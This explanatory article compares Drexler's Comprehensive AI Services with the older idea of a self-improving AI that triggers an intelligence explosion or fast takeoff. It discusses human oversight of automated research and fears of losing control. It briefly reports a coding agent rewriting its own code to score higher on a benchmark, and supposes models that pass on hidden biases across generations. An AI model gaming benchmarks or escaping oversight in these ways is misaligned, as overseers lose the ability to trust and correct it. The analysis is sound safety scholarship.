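# Recursive technology improvement through automated AI research and development services

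## What is the claim that superintelligence could come from automated research services?

Recursive technology improvement is a loop in which artificial intelligence (AI) research produces better AI technology, which then speeds up the research. Some loop of this kind has existed for as long as programmers have used programs to write programs, but how far it can go is an open question. In 2019 the engineer K. Eric Drexler argued that it could lead to superintelligence, meaning performance far above the best humans in nearly every intellectual field, even if no one builds a machine that improves itself.

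In his account, AI systems gradually take over the separate tasks of AI research. Each system does a limited job for whoever asked for it. Together the systems come to cover any task a person might want done, including building further AI systems. This differs from an older and more famous picture, in which a single machine repeatedly rewrites its own program, using the intelligence it gains from each rewrite to make the next.

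### How people make an AI model

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Researchers begin with an architecture, which specifies how many layers of calculation the function has, how they connect, and what each one computes. At this point the parameters are random, so the output is noise.

Engineers next collect the training data, which for a language model is mostly text and computer code. They remove duplicates and junk, and decide how much of each kind to include. During training, a program feeds the network a stretch of text, and the network assigns probabilities to what comes next. A formula called the loss function measures the error, and an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. The program repeats this an enormous number of times, and a large run can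 occupy thousands of specialised chips for months. Developers then usually turn this text predictor into a model that follows instructions by training it further on worked examples, on human ratings of its answers, or on problems whose solutions a computer can check.

Testers evaluate a model both before and after its release. They run it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers, and try to provoke harmful or foolish behaviour. During deployment, the developer runs the model on servers for customers to use, watches for problems, and collects material for the next version. A released model's parameters normally stay fixed until the developer replaces it. An AI developer can therefore separate a model's learning from its work, whereas a person does both at once with the same brain.

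Each stage throws up research tasks of its own:

| Stage | Typical research tasks |
|---|---|
| Architecture | Inventing new components, searching for better arrangements of old ones |
| Training data | Filtering, choosing the mixture, writing or generating new examples |
| Training | Designing loss functions and training algorithms, tuning settings, finding faults in long runs |
| Evaluation | Building benchmarks, probing for failures, working out why a score moved |
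| Deployment | Cutting running costs, monitoring use, turning complaints into fixes |

Much AI research follows a common routine. A researcher has a hunch that a change will help, writes the code, and compares a small model trained with the change to one trained without it. Someone then has to judge whether the gain would hold in a model a thousand times larger, and whether finding out is worth the computing time.

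In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) starts by observing that the tasks in AI research and development are loosely connected and that none requires competence at everything. Designing a chip, for example, is a different job from building a benchmark. When he wrote, software already did parts of some tasks, such as searching through possible architectures, but people still had to define what it should search through. He expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time.

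### The older picture: a machine that improves itself

The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a still better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind. He was hopeful about this. The paper opens by stating that human survival depends on building such a machine early, though he added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

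Most of Good's paper is about how the brain might store meaning and memory, because he believed that designers would first have to understand more about human thought. He said almost nothing about how the intelligence explosion would work. His argument leaves open whether the machine alters itself or designs a separate successor, and whether there is one machine or an industry of them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its dangers, proposed a mechanism during a blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson. In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky (2008) predicted that at some point one AI would pull far ahead of everything around it, within weeks or even hours, by editing its own source code. Suppose a programmer asks an AI for a better version of the algorithm it uses to store its memories. The AI can treat this as an ordinary programming problem, but if it succeeds, it can install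 the new algorithm in itself and approach the next problem with a better memory.

Yudkowsky illustrated the effect of recursion with a bond that pays its owner a fixed sum each year. If the owner spends the payments, the total received rises linearly, y = m·t, where t is time and m is the yearly payment. If the owner buys more bonds with every payment, the total rises exponentially because growth depends on what has already accumulated, dy/dt = m·y, where m is now the rate of return. In general, adding recursion replaces y = f(t) with dy/dt = f(y). Yudkowsky did not think such equations could describe a real self-improving AI, and he warned that recursion can also produce next to nothing. A compiler (a program that turns human-written code into machine code) can optimise itself, but it gains speed only once.

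In a follow-up a few days later, Yudkowsky distinguished weak feedback from strong. Engineers at Intel design chips with the help of computers, so in one sense chips already improve chips. But he guessed that giving those engineers computers from ten years in the future would shorten the doubling time of chip performance only from eighteen months to perhaps seventeen, since computing power was not what held them back. If the engineers were themselves software running on the chips they designed, each doubling would halve the calendar time to the next one. The equation becomes dy/dt = e^y, where y is the working time the engineers have lived through, and its solution, y = −ln(C − t), goes to infinity at a finite date C. He offered this as an illustration and said it would not happen, but the scale from weak to strong feedback is still useful for placing Drexler's proposal. The proposal starts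 near the weak end, with human researchers using tools, and moves towards the strong end as more of the research labour runs on computers.

Hanson mainly disagreed with the idea that one project could get far ahead of all the others. In *Is the City-ularity Near?* (2010), he compared minds with cities. Nobody expects a team of planners to discover a grand theory of cities, use it to build a city that is suddenly far better than all others, and conquer the world with the proceeds. Cities work because people get many details right, and he thought the same was true of minds.

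The philosopher Nick Bostrom's influential book *Superintelligence* (2014) asked whether people could build a "seed" AI, a starting system whose initial conditions would make an intelligence explosion survivable. One chapter covers the speed of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far greater capability. Bostrom treated the rate of improvement as the effort and skill going into improving the system ("optimization power") divided by the difficulty of improving it further ("recalcitrance"). At a crossover point, most of the optimization power comes from the AI itself, so each improvement helps it make the next. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, Bostrom thought a fast or medium takeoff likely but did not rule out a slow one. The guide found the case for speed weak because, although spare hardware and unread content might give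 an AI a sudden boost, those stocks were probably gone already and could help only once.

Recursive self-improvement is the usual name for what Yudkowsky and Bostrom had in mind. LessWrong's *Recursive Self-Improvement* uses the term in its original sense, in which a system improves its own ability to improve itself. Since about 2025, many people have applied the term to any AI that helps build its successor, which includes much that Drexler would classify as ordinary research and development.

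### Drexler's report and its idea of a service

*Reframing Superintelligence* was published in January 2019 as a technical report of the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that Bostrom directed. It began as Google Docs that Drexler shared between December 2016 and November 2018, largely in response to discussions among people working on AI safety. The report's forty sections reflect this origin. They overlap, Drexler uses several to answer Bostrom's book directly, and he apologises in the preface for terms whose meaning drifted over the two years.

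A gap he saw between theory and practice prompted the documents. Theorists described advanced AI as a powerful agent, a sort of mind with goals. Meanwhile, developers were producing translation, image recognition and internet search, which looked to him much more like a growing list of things software could do for people than like a mind.

Drexler calls the items on that list services, which he defines as "tasks performed to serve a client", where the client can be a person or another program. He adds elsewhere that a typical service delivers bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time, so an AI service is an AI system that does this for a task. His standard example is translation, where the system takes in text, produces text in another language, and is then finished. A superb translation system might draw on deep knowledge of law, history and chemistry, but it would use all of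 that knowledge to translate the page. The definition excludes autonomous systems that act for no outside client, and Drexler thinks it more fitting to talk about goals for such systems.

Drexler defines a service by what it does, regardless of how it works inside. He took this approach from software engineering, where programmers decide what a component must do before deciding how to build it. A service may therefore be a single opaque neural network or many programs that call each other. It may even be an agent in a modest sense, such as a system that steers a car through traffic. Drexler distinguishes services from the artificial general intelligence (AGI) agent, a single, integrated, self-modifying system with general abilities that pursues goals in the world.

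Comprehensive AI services, or CAIS, is Drexler's name for general intelligence as a collection of services that together cover any task, including developing new services. "Comprehensive" describes a limit that the collection approaches as it grows. Similarly, in what Drexler calls asymptotically recursive improvement, the human share of the research shrinks towards zero and the improvement cycle gets shorter as it does, without any particular day on which AI takes over the research.

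He also divides the work into three successive stages. Research produces basic components and techniques, development combines them into working systems, and application uses those systems to produce results for users. In translation, for example, a research group finds a training method that needs less data. A development team combines it with translated documents and a measure of translation quality to build a system for legal texts. A law firm then uses the system to translate a contract. The translated contract doesn't contribute to AI research, but the training method does. Other developers can use it to train a better programming assistant, which researchers can use to look for the next training method. Recursive improvement takes place in the research stage, which Drexler calls basic technology research.

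In this scheme, a sufficiently capable development process could build an AGI agent, as it could build almost any kind of AI system. Drexler claims that the process doesn't need such an agent to run, and that writers after Good mistook a possible product of AI development for what drives it.

### What the report asserts, put so that evidence can bear on it

Drexler calls the improvement "systemic", meaning that the research system as a whole improves, and progress can accelerate without any identifiable program improving itself. If he is right, AI research should speed up noticeably as tools take over its tasks, well before any single system can run its own improvement. A leap in capability that began inside one self-modifying system, while the rest of AI research still moved at human pace, would be strong evidence against his claim. Slow progress would not be, because he makes no assumption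 about which tasks will be automated first or how quickly. The claim is therefore compatible with almost any timetable, which makes it robust but also rather hard to refute in the short run.

Drexler also argues that AGI agents "offer no compelling value", because customers pay for results, and a collection of services that can produce new services on request could supply any result an AGI agent could. This is partly a prediction that companies and armies will have little incentive to build integrated autonomous systems when bounded ones do the same work. Evidence that integrated systems do it better or more cheaply would weaken the claim. Drexler still thinks AGI will probably arrive unless someone actively prevents it, because so many people want to see it exist. But he expects highly capable services to come first, in time to help with the problem of controlling whatever follows.

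A further proposition is that human control need not slow the loop down. Drexler distinguishes participation, where a person does part of the work and the work waits for that person, from guidance, which means setting objectives and assessing results. A third role, monitoring, means watching what flows through the process, what resources it uses and what its products can do, and stepping in if something looks dangerous. Only participation has to happen inside the loop. He grants that applications, which act on the world, need close human involvement, but he holds that a better training algorithm affects no one until somebody builds an application with it. The proposition would fail if basic research affected the world directly, or if people could not judge its products without stopping to take part.

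Drexler presents this claim as both a description and a recommendation. He describes AI development in 2019 as already consisting of partly automated research that produced services, and argues that this pattern could scale continuously to superintelligence. He recommends that developers deliberately keep to the pattern because it allows independent checks and lets people test components one at a time. He considers it lucky that the description and the recommendation coincide, since developers adopt safety measures more readily when the measures fit what they are already doing.

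The description could be wrong even if the recommendation is sound, and vice versa. If developers rushed to build autonomous general agents, that would count against the description, but the advice would still stand and might be more urgent. If a pipeline made up entirely of bounded services caused serious harm, that would weaken the advice even if the description were accurate. Drexler draws no sharp boundary between safe services and unsafe agents. He treats AGI as a possible branch off the path of automated research, and writes that staying on the safe part of the path will require a better understanding of what makes an AI system dangerous than anyone had when he published.

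## How would automated research improve AI without a self-improving agent?

Drexler's loop depends on AI taking over the tasks of AI research, and he argues early in his report that it can. He assumes that advances in AI will make it possible to automate and speed up all human tasks, a little at a time. The research tasks that nobody has automated yet are human tasks, so he concludes that these advances will make it possible to automate and speed up all the tasks of AI research.

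### How much the argument proves

The logic is sound, since whatever holds for all human tasks holds for the ones that AI researchers do. The argument therefore depends on its first step, which Drexler labels a hypothesis and doesn't defend. That step needs little defense in a reply to Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom, because anyone who expects a machine to outdo people at every intellectual activity already expects it to outdo them at building benchmarks and debugging training runs. Drexler can then ask why a single machine would need to have all those abilities.

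But someone who doubts that AI will ever have a really new idea has no reason to accept the hypothesis that AI could do every human task. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 account of using its Claude models in research, reported that people were still better at choosing which problems to work on. It said it was unclear whether today's training methods could give a model that ability. Drexler is more confident in *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, an essay he wrote once language models could write code and use tools. It calls the comprehensive automation of research tasks "a question of timelines, not outcomes". His 2019 argument can't support that forecast, because it only establishes what would follow if the hypothesis were true.

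A list of tasks also leaves out the work of coordinating them. Even if separate services could write training code, design networks and choose data as well as any specialist, somebody would still have to notice that the new network needs a different kind of data, tell the data service, and decide whether the result justifies a large training run. In a more automated laboratory, an orchestrator would do this job. It is a component that divides a large task, assigns the parts to other services and combines the results. Drexler argues in the essay that coordinating tools is a task like any other, so no single tool has to be general.

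That is a fair answer, but it would work equally well for almost any missing ingredient, since one can call nearly anything a task. It also weakens his argument, because a service that can detect when an architecture and a dataset don't suit each other needs a good deal of knowledge about both. The more assessments of this kind it performs, the less it resembles a narrow tool.

Another difficulty is that the list of tasks keeps growing. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* gives an example from the early days of deep learning, when researchers worked out gradients by hand for each new family of models. A gradient records how much the error would change if each parameter moved slightly, and gradient descent requires one. Software such as Theano automated this slow, error-prone algebra. Far more people could then use neural networks and try many more designs, and each design added experiments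 to plan and results to interpret. Drexler himself says that tools make new tasks tractable as they automate old ones.

In a steady state, the number of tasks left to people equals the rate at which new ones appear multiplied by the time until AI can do each one. If ten new kinds of task appear each year and each stays with people for five years, people have about fifty at any time. If that time falls to one year, they have ten. But if better tools also raise the number of new kinds to fifty a year, people have fifty again. Human tasks disappear only if the time until AI can do them shrinks faster than the rate of new tasks grows. AI could eventually take over every task that appears while people always have newer ones to do.

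Drexler concedes much of this with the word "asymptotically", since the human share can approach zero without ever reaching it. He claims that automation can raise AI progress per unit of human effort without obvious bound, which can only be measured if some human effort remains. If people keep doing fifty tasks while the total grows from a hundred to ten thousand, their share falls from 50 per cent to 0.5 per cent, but the other 9,950 tasks may still have to wait for those fifty. Drexler expects the remaining human work to shift from technical implementation towards describing what people want and judging what they get.

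Tom Reed argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that automating AI research and development is not sufficient for superintelligence. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes unreliable once people start aiming at it. An automated laboratory might keep raising its models' scores on fixed coding and mathematics benchmarks while their medical advice or grasp of politics hardly improved. Deciding what to measure is a research task, and so falls under Drexler's hypothesis, but is among the hardest of those tasks to check.

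### One turn of the loop

Suppose a laboratory has three AI services. A code optimiser takes a program and returns one that does the same thing faster. An architecture-search service takes a task and a supply of computing time, trains many small trial networks, and returns the design that scored best. A data-curation service selects the documents or programs worth training on from a large collection. All three rely on neural networks whose parameters stay fixed while the services run, and the laboratory wants a better version of each.

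An engineer gives the code optimiser the program that trains the trial networks. The optimised program does the same calculations in 20 per cent less time, so the architecture search can run 1,250 trials a week instead of 1,000. The engineer then uses the architecture search to look for a better data-curation network. One of the designs in the extra trials is unusually good at spotting code that looks sensible but doesn't run. The laboratory trains a full-sized network of that design, tests it against the old curator, and puts it into service.

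The new curator removes a good deal of broken code that the old one missed from the laboratory's archive of programs, and engineers train a new code optimiser on what is left. They also use the curator to clean up the records of past trials, then train a new architecture search on them that spends less time on hopeless designs. The laboratory now has a second version of all three services. The next cycle begins when engineers run the new code optimiser on the program that trains the trial networks.

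The old code optimiser's work led to faster trials, then a better curator, then cleaner data, and finally a better code optimiser. No service worked on itself. The old optimiser still has its original parameters, and engineers can switch it back on if its replacement proves faulty. The recursion runs through the automated research pipeline, the linked set of people, tools and AI systems that carries out AI research and development with a growing share of its tasks automated. An orchestrator could take over the engineer's job of passing work from one service to the next without any service altering itself.

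Drexler describes this as a process in which "stable systems build stable systems". Each new version is a separate system that does not change while it is being tested, so testers can examine it for as long as they like before anyone relies on it. The laboratory can also use far more computing power to build a service than the service needs to run, and can pool experience from many copies. In Drexler's example of self-driving cars, a central development system can learn from millions of miles of driving a day and then send improved software to every car. Each car benefits from experience on roads it has never been on, without having to improve itself.

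Real research is more complicated than the invented example. In the later essay, Drexler says many lines of research share bottlenecks, such as coding, data preparation, tracking experiments and managing computing power. Relieving one bottleneck helps almost every line of research a little, though some more than others.

Each step can also go wrong. The optimiser may speed up a part of the program that has little effect on the total running time. A design that did well in small trials may be mediocre at full size, and the curator may discard unusual but instructive programs along with the broken ones. The essay *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that models will become central to AI development but that such friction will build up, with more loss and repetition as laboratories add agents and computing power. This kind of loop can exist whether the gains from successive turns grow, hold steady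 or shrink.

### What is different about a machine that rewrites itself

One could treat the whole laboratory as a single system and say that it had improved itself. Drexler grants that if new code automatically replaces old code, and it is convenient to treat the process as internal to the system, people may naturally call it self-modification. Whether a system improves "itself" therefore depends partly on where one draws its boundary, so the two accounts should be compared on something that depends less on that choice.

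Yudkowsky's general definition of recursion doesn't separate them either. When Hanson pressed him for one during their 2008 debate, Yudkowsky described a new feedback loop that connects the final output of a chain of optimisation to the design of a process near its start. The three services fit that description. Hanson replied that cheaper transport fits it too, because it allows a more specialised economy, which includes more specialised transport.

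Yudkowsky's definition covers much more than the self-editing AI he had in mind. LessWrong's entry on recursive self-improvement gives the example of people accumulating knowledge and infrastructure over some fifty thousand years. It classes this as self-improvement but not as recursive, because the brains doing the work have stayed much the same. By that test, Drexler's loop is stronger than ordinary human progress, because the laboratory replaces the systems that do the research. It still falls short of what Yudkowsky described, and the two differ on four points.

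| | Self-improving AI (Yudkowsky, 2008) | Recursive technology improvement (Drexler) |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The algorithms of the system that makes the change | Research tools, and separately built new versions of services |
| Where the ability to improve AI sits | Inside the system that changes | Across many services, people and shared tools |
| Who sets the objective | The system, according to its own goals | People, for the research as a whole; clients, for each task |
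| What must carry over between versions | The system's goals, or the next version will pursue something else | No goals of the service's own, but developers must check that each version still does what they want |

The first two points determine how an improvement gets made. Yudkowsky's AI could improve its own memory because it could find the code responsible. The abilities of today's neural networks are spread over billions of parameters, and a language model given a file of its own parameters would have little idea which numbers to change. LessWrong's entry notes that systems not designed for self-improvement, such as neural networks, would have more difficulty improving themselves. But a model can still propose a training method and run an experiment to see whether it helps, as a human researcher can, without understanding how the resulting network works inside.

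That obstacle might not last. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the parts of a neural network do, mostly to make AI safer. If their methods became good enough, a model could use them to find and edit particular abilities in a copy of itself. Automated research might also discover architectures that are easier to interpret. Drexler's loop could therefore produce the technical means for Yudkowsky's.

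The two kinds of system differ in who decides what counts as better. Yudkowsky's AI would compare possible versions of itself by how well they served its goals. In the invented laboratory, an engineer chose the code optimiser's objective, which is a faster program with the same output. *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement*, by the AI researcher Lilian Weng (2026), discusses the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. In announcing the post, Weng predicted that models might eventually absorb many of that software's functions, but that someone would still need to specify goals and context.

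One disadvantage of Drexler's approach is that nothing inside the research loop protects the qualities that people care about. An agent with goals has a reason to keep them when it rewrites itself, and might know how to if it understood its own workings well. A code optimiser has no goals to pass on, which removes one source of danger but also removes this reason to preserve anything. If each version is slightly worse than the last at admitting uncertainty, and nobody tests for this, the laboratory will drift towards overconfident models even though no system aimed at that result. Anthropic similarly worries that rare faults in the behaviour of today's models could become more frequent and harder to understand as models build their successors.

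### How the old term came to cover both

By 2026, people were using "recursive self-improvement" for nearly everything between these two pictures. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys systems that revise their own outputs, adapt the software around them, train on data they have generated, or carry out AI research. Revising outputs needn't involve any recursion in Yudkowsky's sense, since a chatbot can improve a paragraph by redrafting it without becoming a better chatbot.

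Other uses of "recursive self-improvement" concern AI development. The programme in ICLR's *Oral Session II* (2026) lists a talk on whether language-model agents could automate the later stages of training, as part of the machine-learning conference's workshop on recursive self-improvement. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) discusses laboratories that automate large parts of their research and engineering, so that their effective workforces grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands. On his weblog, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) defines the term as AI systems helping to train their successors. This definition is broad enough that it would probably include a spam filter that removes junk from the training data.

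Under Anthropic's definition, recursive self-improvement requires an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. The company said in June 2026 that it had not yet reached that point. This differs from what Yudkowsky described because the successor is a separate model, and the system that builds it may understand its own parameters no better than anyone else does. Anthropic's definition also requires more autonomy than Drexler's loop, which is still recursive if people set the objectives at every turn.

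In 2025, some writers on AI safety objected to using the same term for automated research and for a self-improving agent. Yudkowsky expected an extremely fast takeoff partly because his AI would have direct access to its own algorithms and could see at once what a change did. Automated research has neither advantage. It consists largely of curating data, tuning settings and running experiments that take time, often on other models. People who use one term for both processes may therefore apply conclusions about the speed of one to the other without noticing.

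The objection also matters for oversight. People can inspect research done through code, experiments and written reports, but an AI that altered itself through its own internal calculations might leave very little to inspect. Even so, the objectors expected automated research to speed up AI development substantially, and feared that people would eventually lose control.

In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, Drexler dismisses the single self-modifying machine as part of "AGI mythology", though he thinks the old idea captured something essential despite getting the mechanism wrong. In his view, AI already improves recursively through thousands of tools, many of them AI systems, that reduce friction in research and so help people make better tools.

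The claim that such a loop exists today is hard to dispute, mostly because it requires so little. Theano would qualify, and so would the computers that Intel's engineers used to design chips, which Yudkowsky treated as weak feedback. Drexler's larger claim depends on whether the loop can run with hardly any human work, and its existence today is almost no evidence that it can.

### A model that trains its successor

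Developers often use one model to write or grade training material for the next. For example, a laboratory might have its current model write several draft answers to each of a hundred thousand questions and score them. Engineers then train a new model on the highest-scoring drafts. The old model has not changed, so this process fits Drexler's kind of loop on the first point in the table.

This case is harder to classify on the other points. The engineers wrote the grading instructions, but no instructions cover every case, and in the remaining cases what the new model learns depends on the old model's judgement. If the old model scores long answers slightly higher, the new model will tend to write long answers, and if the laboratory then makes it the next grader, the bias can grow stronger with each generation. The trait passes from one version to the next and affects how answers are graded,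 even though nobody chose length as an objective and the model was not pursuing it as a goal.

The laboratory has a chance to catch this preference before training begins, because the graded answers are stored in files. An engineer can count the words in them, and can also ask people to grade a sample and compare the scores. Neither check would be available if the model adjusted its own parameters as it went along. Both checks might miss a preference for something subtler than length.

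Developers sometimes describe such work as though a model had built itself. According to *The Recursive Loop*, OpenAI called GPT-5.3-Codex "instrumental in creating itself" when it released the model in February 2026, because the company had used the model to debug its own training runs, manage its deployment and diagnose failures in its evaluation. Presumably an earlier version did that work for a later one, since a model can't debug a training run before it exists. An ordinary training program, which a model had helped to repair, produced the later version.

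Programs that edit their own code come closer to the older idea of a self-improving agent. Fortune (2025) described a coding agent that repeatedly rewrote its own Python code to do better on a benchmark, although an outside test still measured each new version.

### One model in every role

The more serious difficulty is that laboratories no longer need a separate system for each research task. Suppose a single general model replaces all three services and the orchestrator in the invented laboratory. One copy optimises code, another designs architectures, a third selects data and a fourth assigns the work. The copies have different instructions but the same parameters. When the first copy speeds up the training program and the third selects better data, they are working on the successor to all four. None of them alters itself, but only because the laboratory numbers the successor as a separate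 version.

Drexler's definitions still apply when one model does several jobs, because he defines services by what they do. A model that optimises code for one client and selects data for another is providing two services. In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* he accepts that language models bring "a more integrated kind of generality" to roles such as proposing solutions, reviewing results and using tools. He still regards them as a resource that responds to human requests, and sees no need to turn them into a single agent with a will of its own.

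The definitions hold up better than the contrast with Yudkowsky, because much of the ability to improve AI is now in one set of parameters. The computers, data, training software and people are still outside it, but a better model improves every AI role in the laboratory at once, and a flawed one can damage them all. If the model tends to overlook a certain kind of bug when writing code, another copy may overlook it when reviewing that code, whereas three separately built services might well have different blind spots.

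Two differences from a self-improving agent are easier to defend. People still decide what the research is for, even if a model increasingly influences what counts as a good answer. Each improvement also goes into a separate successor, which people can test, reject or replace with the previous version. Both differences depend on how a laboratory chooses to work, since the technology doesn't enforce them. Without building a different kind of model, a laboratory could let its model pick the research objectives and could automatically install each new version that beat the last one on a test.

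## In what sense is the ability to develop new AI services a general intelligence?

Drexler uses "general intelligence" to mean the ability of a collection of AI services to produce a working service for whatever task comes up next, even if every service in the collection is narrow. People usually think of general intelligence as something that one person or machine has. Drexler writes that the "C" in CAIS is effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI. In his view, anyone who thinks an AGI agent could provide services beyond the scope of CAIS has either misunderstood the model or rejected it, perhaps as unfeasible.

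Drexler is right by definition, because a collection that covers every task leaves nothing for an agent to add. But it doesn't follow from the definition that anyone could build such a collection, or that it could take on new tasks with a reasonable amount of resources. In *Comments on CAIS*, Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler over several months, worried that it replaced the fuzzy notion of AGI with a fuzzy notion of "service". He thought the notion of a service made sense for current AI but might not for much more powerful systems.

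### Learning and competence

Drexler's argument starts from an ambiguity in the word "intelligent". People call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, even if she can't do much yet, but they call an expert intelligent because of what he can do, even if he learned it thirty years ago. Good defined his ultraintelligent machine purely by what it could do, and Bostrom defines superintelligence the same way. Drexler imagines a brilliant scientist who can no longer form long-term memories because of a drug or a brain defect. She could still solve hard problems, and people would still recognise her as intelligent.

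Software routinely separates the ability to develop a competence from the competence itself. For example, a program can train a plant classifier without being able to recognise plants, and the classifier it produces can't train anything. Drexler infers that generality belongs to the ability to develop competences. He thinks limits on time, data and computing power rule out a system that is competent at everything, however well it learns. A collection of services therefore needs a general ability to add competences if it is to meet a general demand.

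He also treats the ability to learn as one more capability. A collection of services gains a capability whenever one service builds another that has it, so the difference between learning and building hardly matters for the collection. The two look like different kinds of achievement in a person because learning to program changes her brain, while writing a program changes something outside her.

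### A request that no service covers

The collection of AI services can meet a new request by finding a service that already does the job, combining several, or training a new one. Suppose a county archive owns 300 notebooks that a land surveyor filled in the 1780s in a shorthand he invented, and the archivist wants them in plain English. Nobody has ever transcribed a page, so there is no training data.

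The option that takes the least effort is to find an existing service. Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a space in which similar tasks lie close together and each service covers a patch, like a tile. Software can approximate this space by giving every task and service an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that each task lies close to the services that suit it. When Drexler wrote, one algorithm could find a hundred near neighbours among more than ten million embeddings in milliseconds, and the online retailer Alibaba used it to recommend products. For the notebooks, the nearest service is probably one that transcribes eighteenth-century handwriting, but it has no examples of the surveyor's symbols, so its output is useless.

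The orchestrator therefore tries combining services. One cleans up the photographs, and another groups symbols that look alike. A codebreaking service proposes letters for each group, and a language model scores the resulting text by how closely it resembles English of the period. This may nearly solve the problem, but the orchestrator needs a good deal of knowledge to set it up. For instance, it helps to know that shorthand writers often leave out vowels and that a surveyor's notes will often mention acres and hedges. Ngo argued that combining modules for new tasks would require a broad understanding of the world. If so, at least one component of the collection is not narrow.

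If the draft is still full of gaps, the collection of services has to train a network. The handwriting service is a near match, so it is a natural candidate for fine-tuning, which means training an existing network a little further on examples of the new task. The archivist works out twenty pages by hand to supply the examples. If that fails, the orchestrator can turn to a metalearning service, which turns data about a new task into a trained network. Drexler describes this service as a very broad tile with a long wait, because the first user has to pay for data and computing time. He places a still broader and more expensive layer behind it, made up of services that do AI research by searching for architectures, training algorithms and datasets that work.

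### When the collection would count as general

Given enough time, the research layer might handle almost any task, so breadth alone is a weak test of general intelligence. The software industry of 1990 could also meet a very wide range of requests for a client with a few million dollars and three years to wait. To be generally intelligent in an interesting sense, the collection of services must also produce usable results without much delay and at a tolerable cost.

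The cost per use of a service depends heavily on how often the task recurs. If a service costs F to develop and c each time it runs, each of n uses costs F/n + c. A translation service can spread a very large F over billions of pages. If a shorthand reader costs $60,000 to develop and is only ever needed for one archive's 300 notebooks, development alone costs $200 a notebook. Drexler's favourite examples, such as translation and driving, have a very large n, so rare tasks are a harder test of generality.

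Some delays don't depend on computing speed. If the archivist needs a month to work out her twenty pages, faster training will not shorten that month.

Quality is hardest to establish where there is no data. The archivist can hold back five of her transcribed pages and compare the service's version with her own. But if all twenty of her pages come from the first notebook, and the surveyor changed his habits over the years, a good result on those five is poor evidence about notebook 280. The service might invent a fluent sentence about a boundary wall, and the archivist would have no transcript to check it against.

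In 2019, the year of Drexler's report, the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, taking into account what a system started with and how much experience it needed. On this view, a high level of skill is weak evidence of intelligence, since a developer with unlimited training data can give a system as much skill as she likes.

Chollet and Drexler both distinguish skill from learning and associate generality with learning. But Drexler is mainly interested in how wide a range of services the collection can develop, and Chollet in how little it needs to develop each one. A specialist in old handwriting might master the surveyor's shorthand from a few pages. If the collection needs ten thousand, Chollet would rate it as less intelligent, even if it ends up reading the notebooks just as well. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), published by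 ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded, similarly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

Chollet's measure also makes it important to account for the work people contribute. If three engineers spend a week preparing the archivist's pages and choosing which network to fine-tune, much of the intelligence that went into the new service came from them.

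### Models that pick up tasks without retraining

Drexler expected broad ability to come from many specialised systems working together, as it does in companies. A chemical company divides chemistry, finance, engineering and customer relations among people who trained separately, and he saw little benefit in merging their daily work. He expected diminishing returns from extending one system to cover all human knowledge, and found it "difficult to imagine" what generalisation on that scale could mean.

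Ngo found a unified system easier to imagine. People use mostly the same mental faculties for most of what they do, so if many services needed similar faculties, combining the services would probably be more efficient. It would be more efficient still if the unified system could learn new tasks as quickly as people do, because nobody would have to keep retraining it. He thought such a system would be the sort of AGI that people usually worry about, rather than a service.

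Large language models have gone a long way in this direction. They are foundation models, which developers train once on very broad material and then adapt to many tasks. By 2023, some readers who still accepted much of Drexler's report thought it had missed how much this would matter. They had read it as describing a future in which developers train a separate model for each task, starting with the cheapest, so that automation spreads gradually.

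Suppose that automating each task separately costs $1 trillion, so a thousand tasks cost $1,000 trillion. If a general model instead costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs $1 billion, the first task still costs $1 trillion, but all thousand together cost just under $2 trillion. Companies would then automate very little until the general model existed, and a great deal soon afterwards.

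Real models have become more general gradually, so the jump need not be that abrupt. Sharing the cost also changes who can develop services, because if every new service starts from a foundation model, the collection of services depends on the few companies that can afford to train the best models.

Drexler conceded part of this in 2023. He wrote that he had envisioned specialised systems providing specialised services, but language models had shown that one general technology could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He had also argued that putting such broad abilities into one system would add needless complexity, and he accepted that language models weakened this argument significantly, though not decisively. But he replied that generality makes specialisation easier. Developers can fit a general model to a particular job by fine-tuning it or just by writing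 instructions, and the specialised version can be cheaper and more reliable.

This is a good reply about roles, since one model could fill several bounded roles in the archive, as in the laboratory. It also helps with rare tasks, because F shrinks to the cost of adapting an existing model.

The reply is a weaker answer to Ngo's point about retraining. A language model might learn the shorthand from a few worked pages in its input, with no change to its parameters. Drexler wanted to keep learning and competence separate, but here both would occur in the same run of the same system. They remain separable in a limited sense, because the archivist can delete the session and return to the model that testers examined. But tests before release can't cover everything a model might learn during use.

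### What the ARC-AGI-3 games measure

ARC Prize released a benchmark for this kind of learning, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. Its turn-based puzzle games come without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the rules and the aim, and then plan a way to win. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people solved all 135 games at launch, while every leading model scored below 1 per cent. The score for each level was (h/a)², capped at 1, where a is the number of actions the AI took and h is the number taken by the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. An AI that needed 100 actions where the person needed 10 would get 1 per cent.

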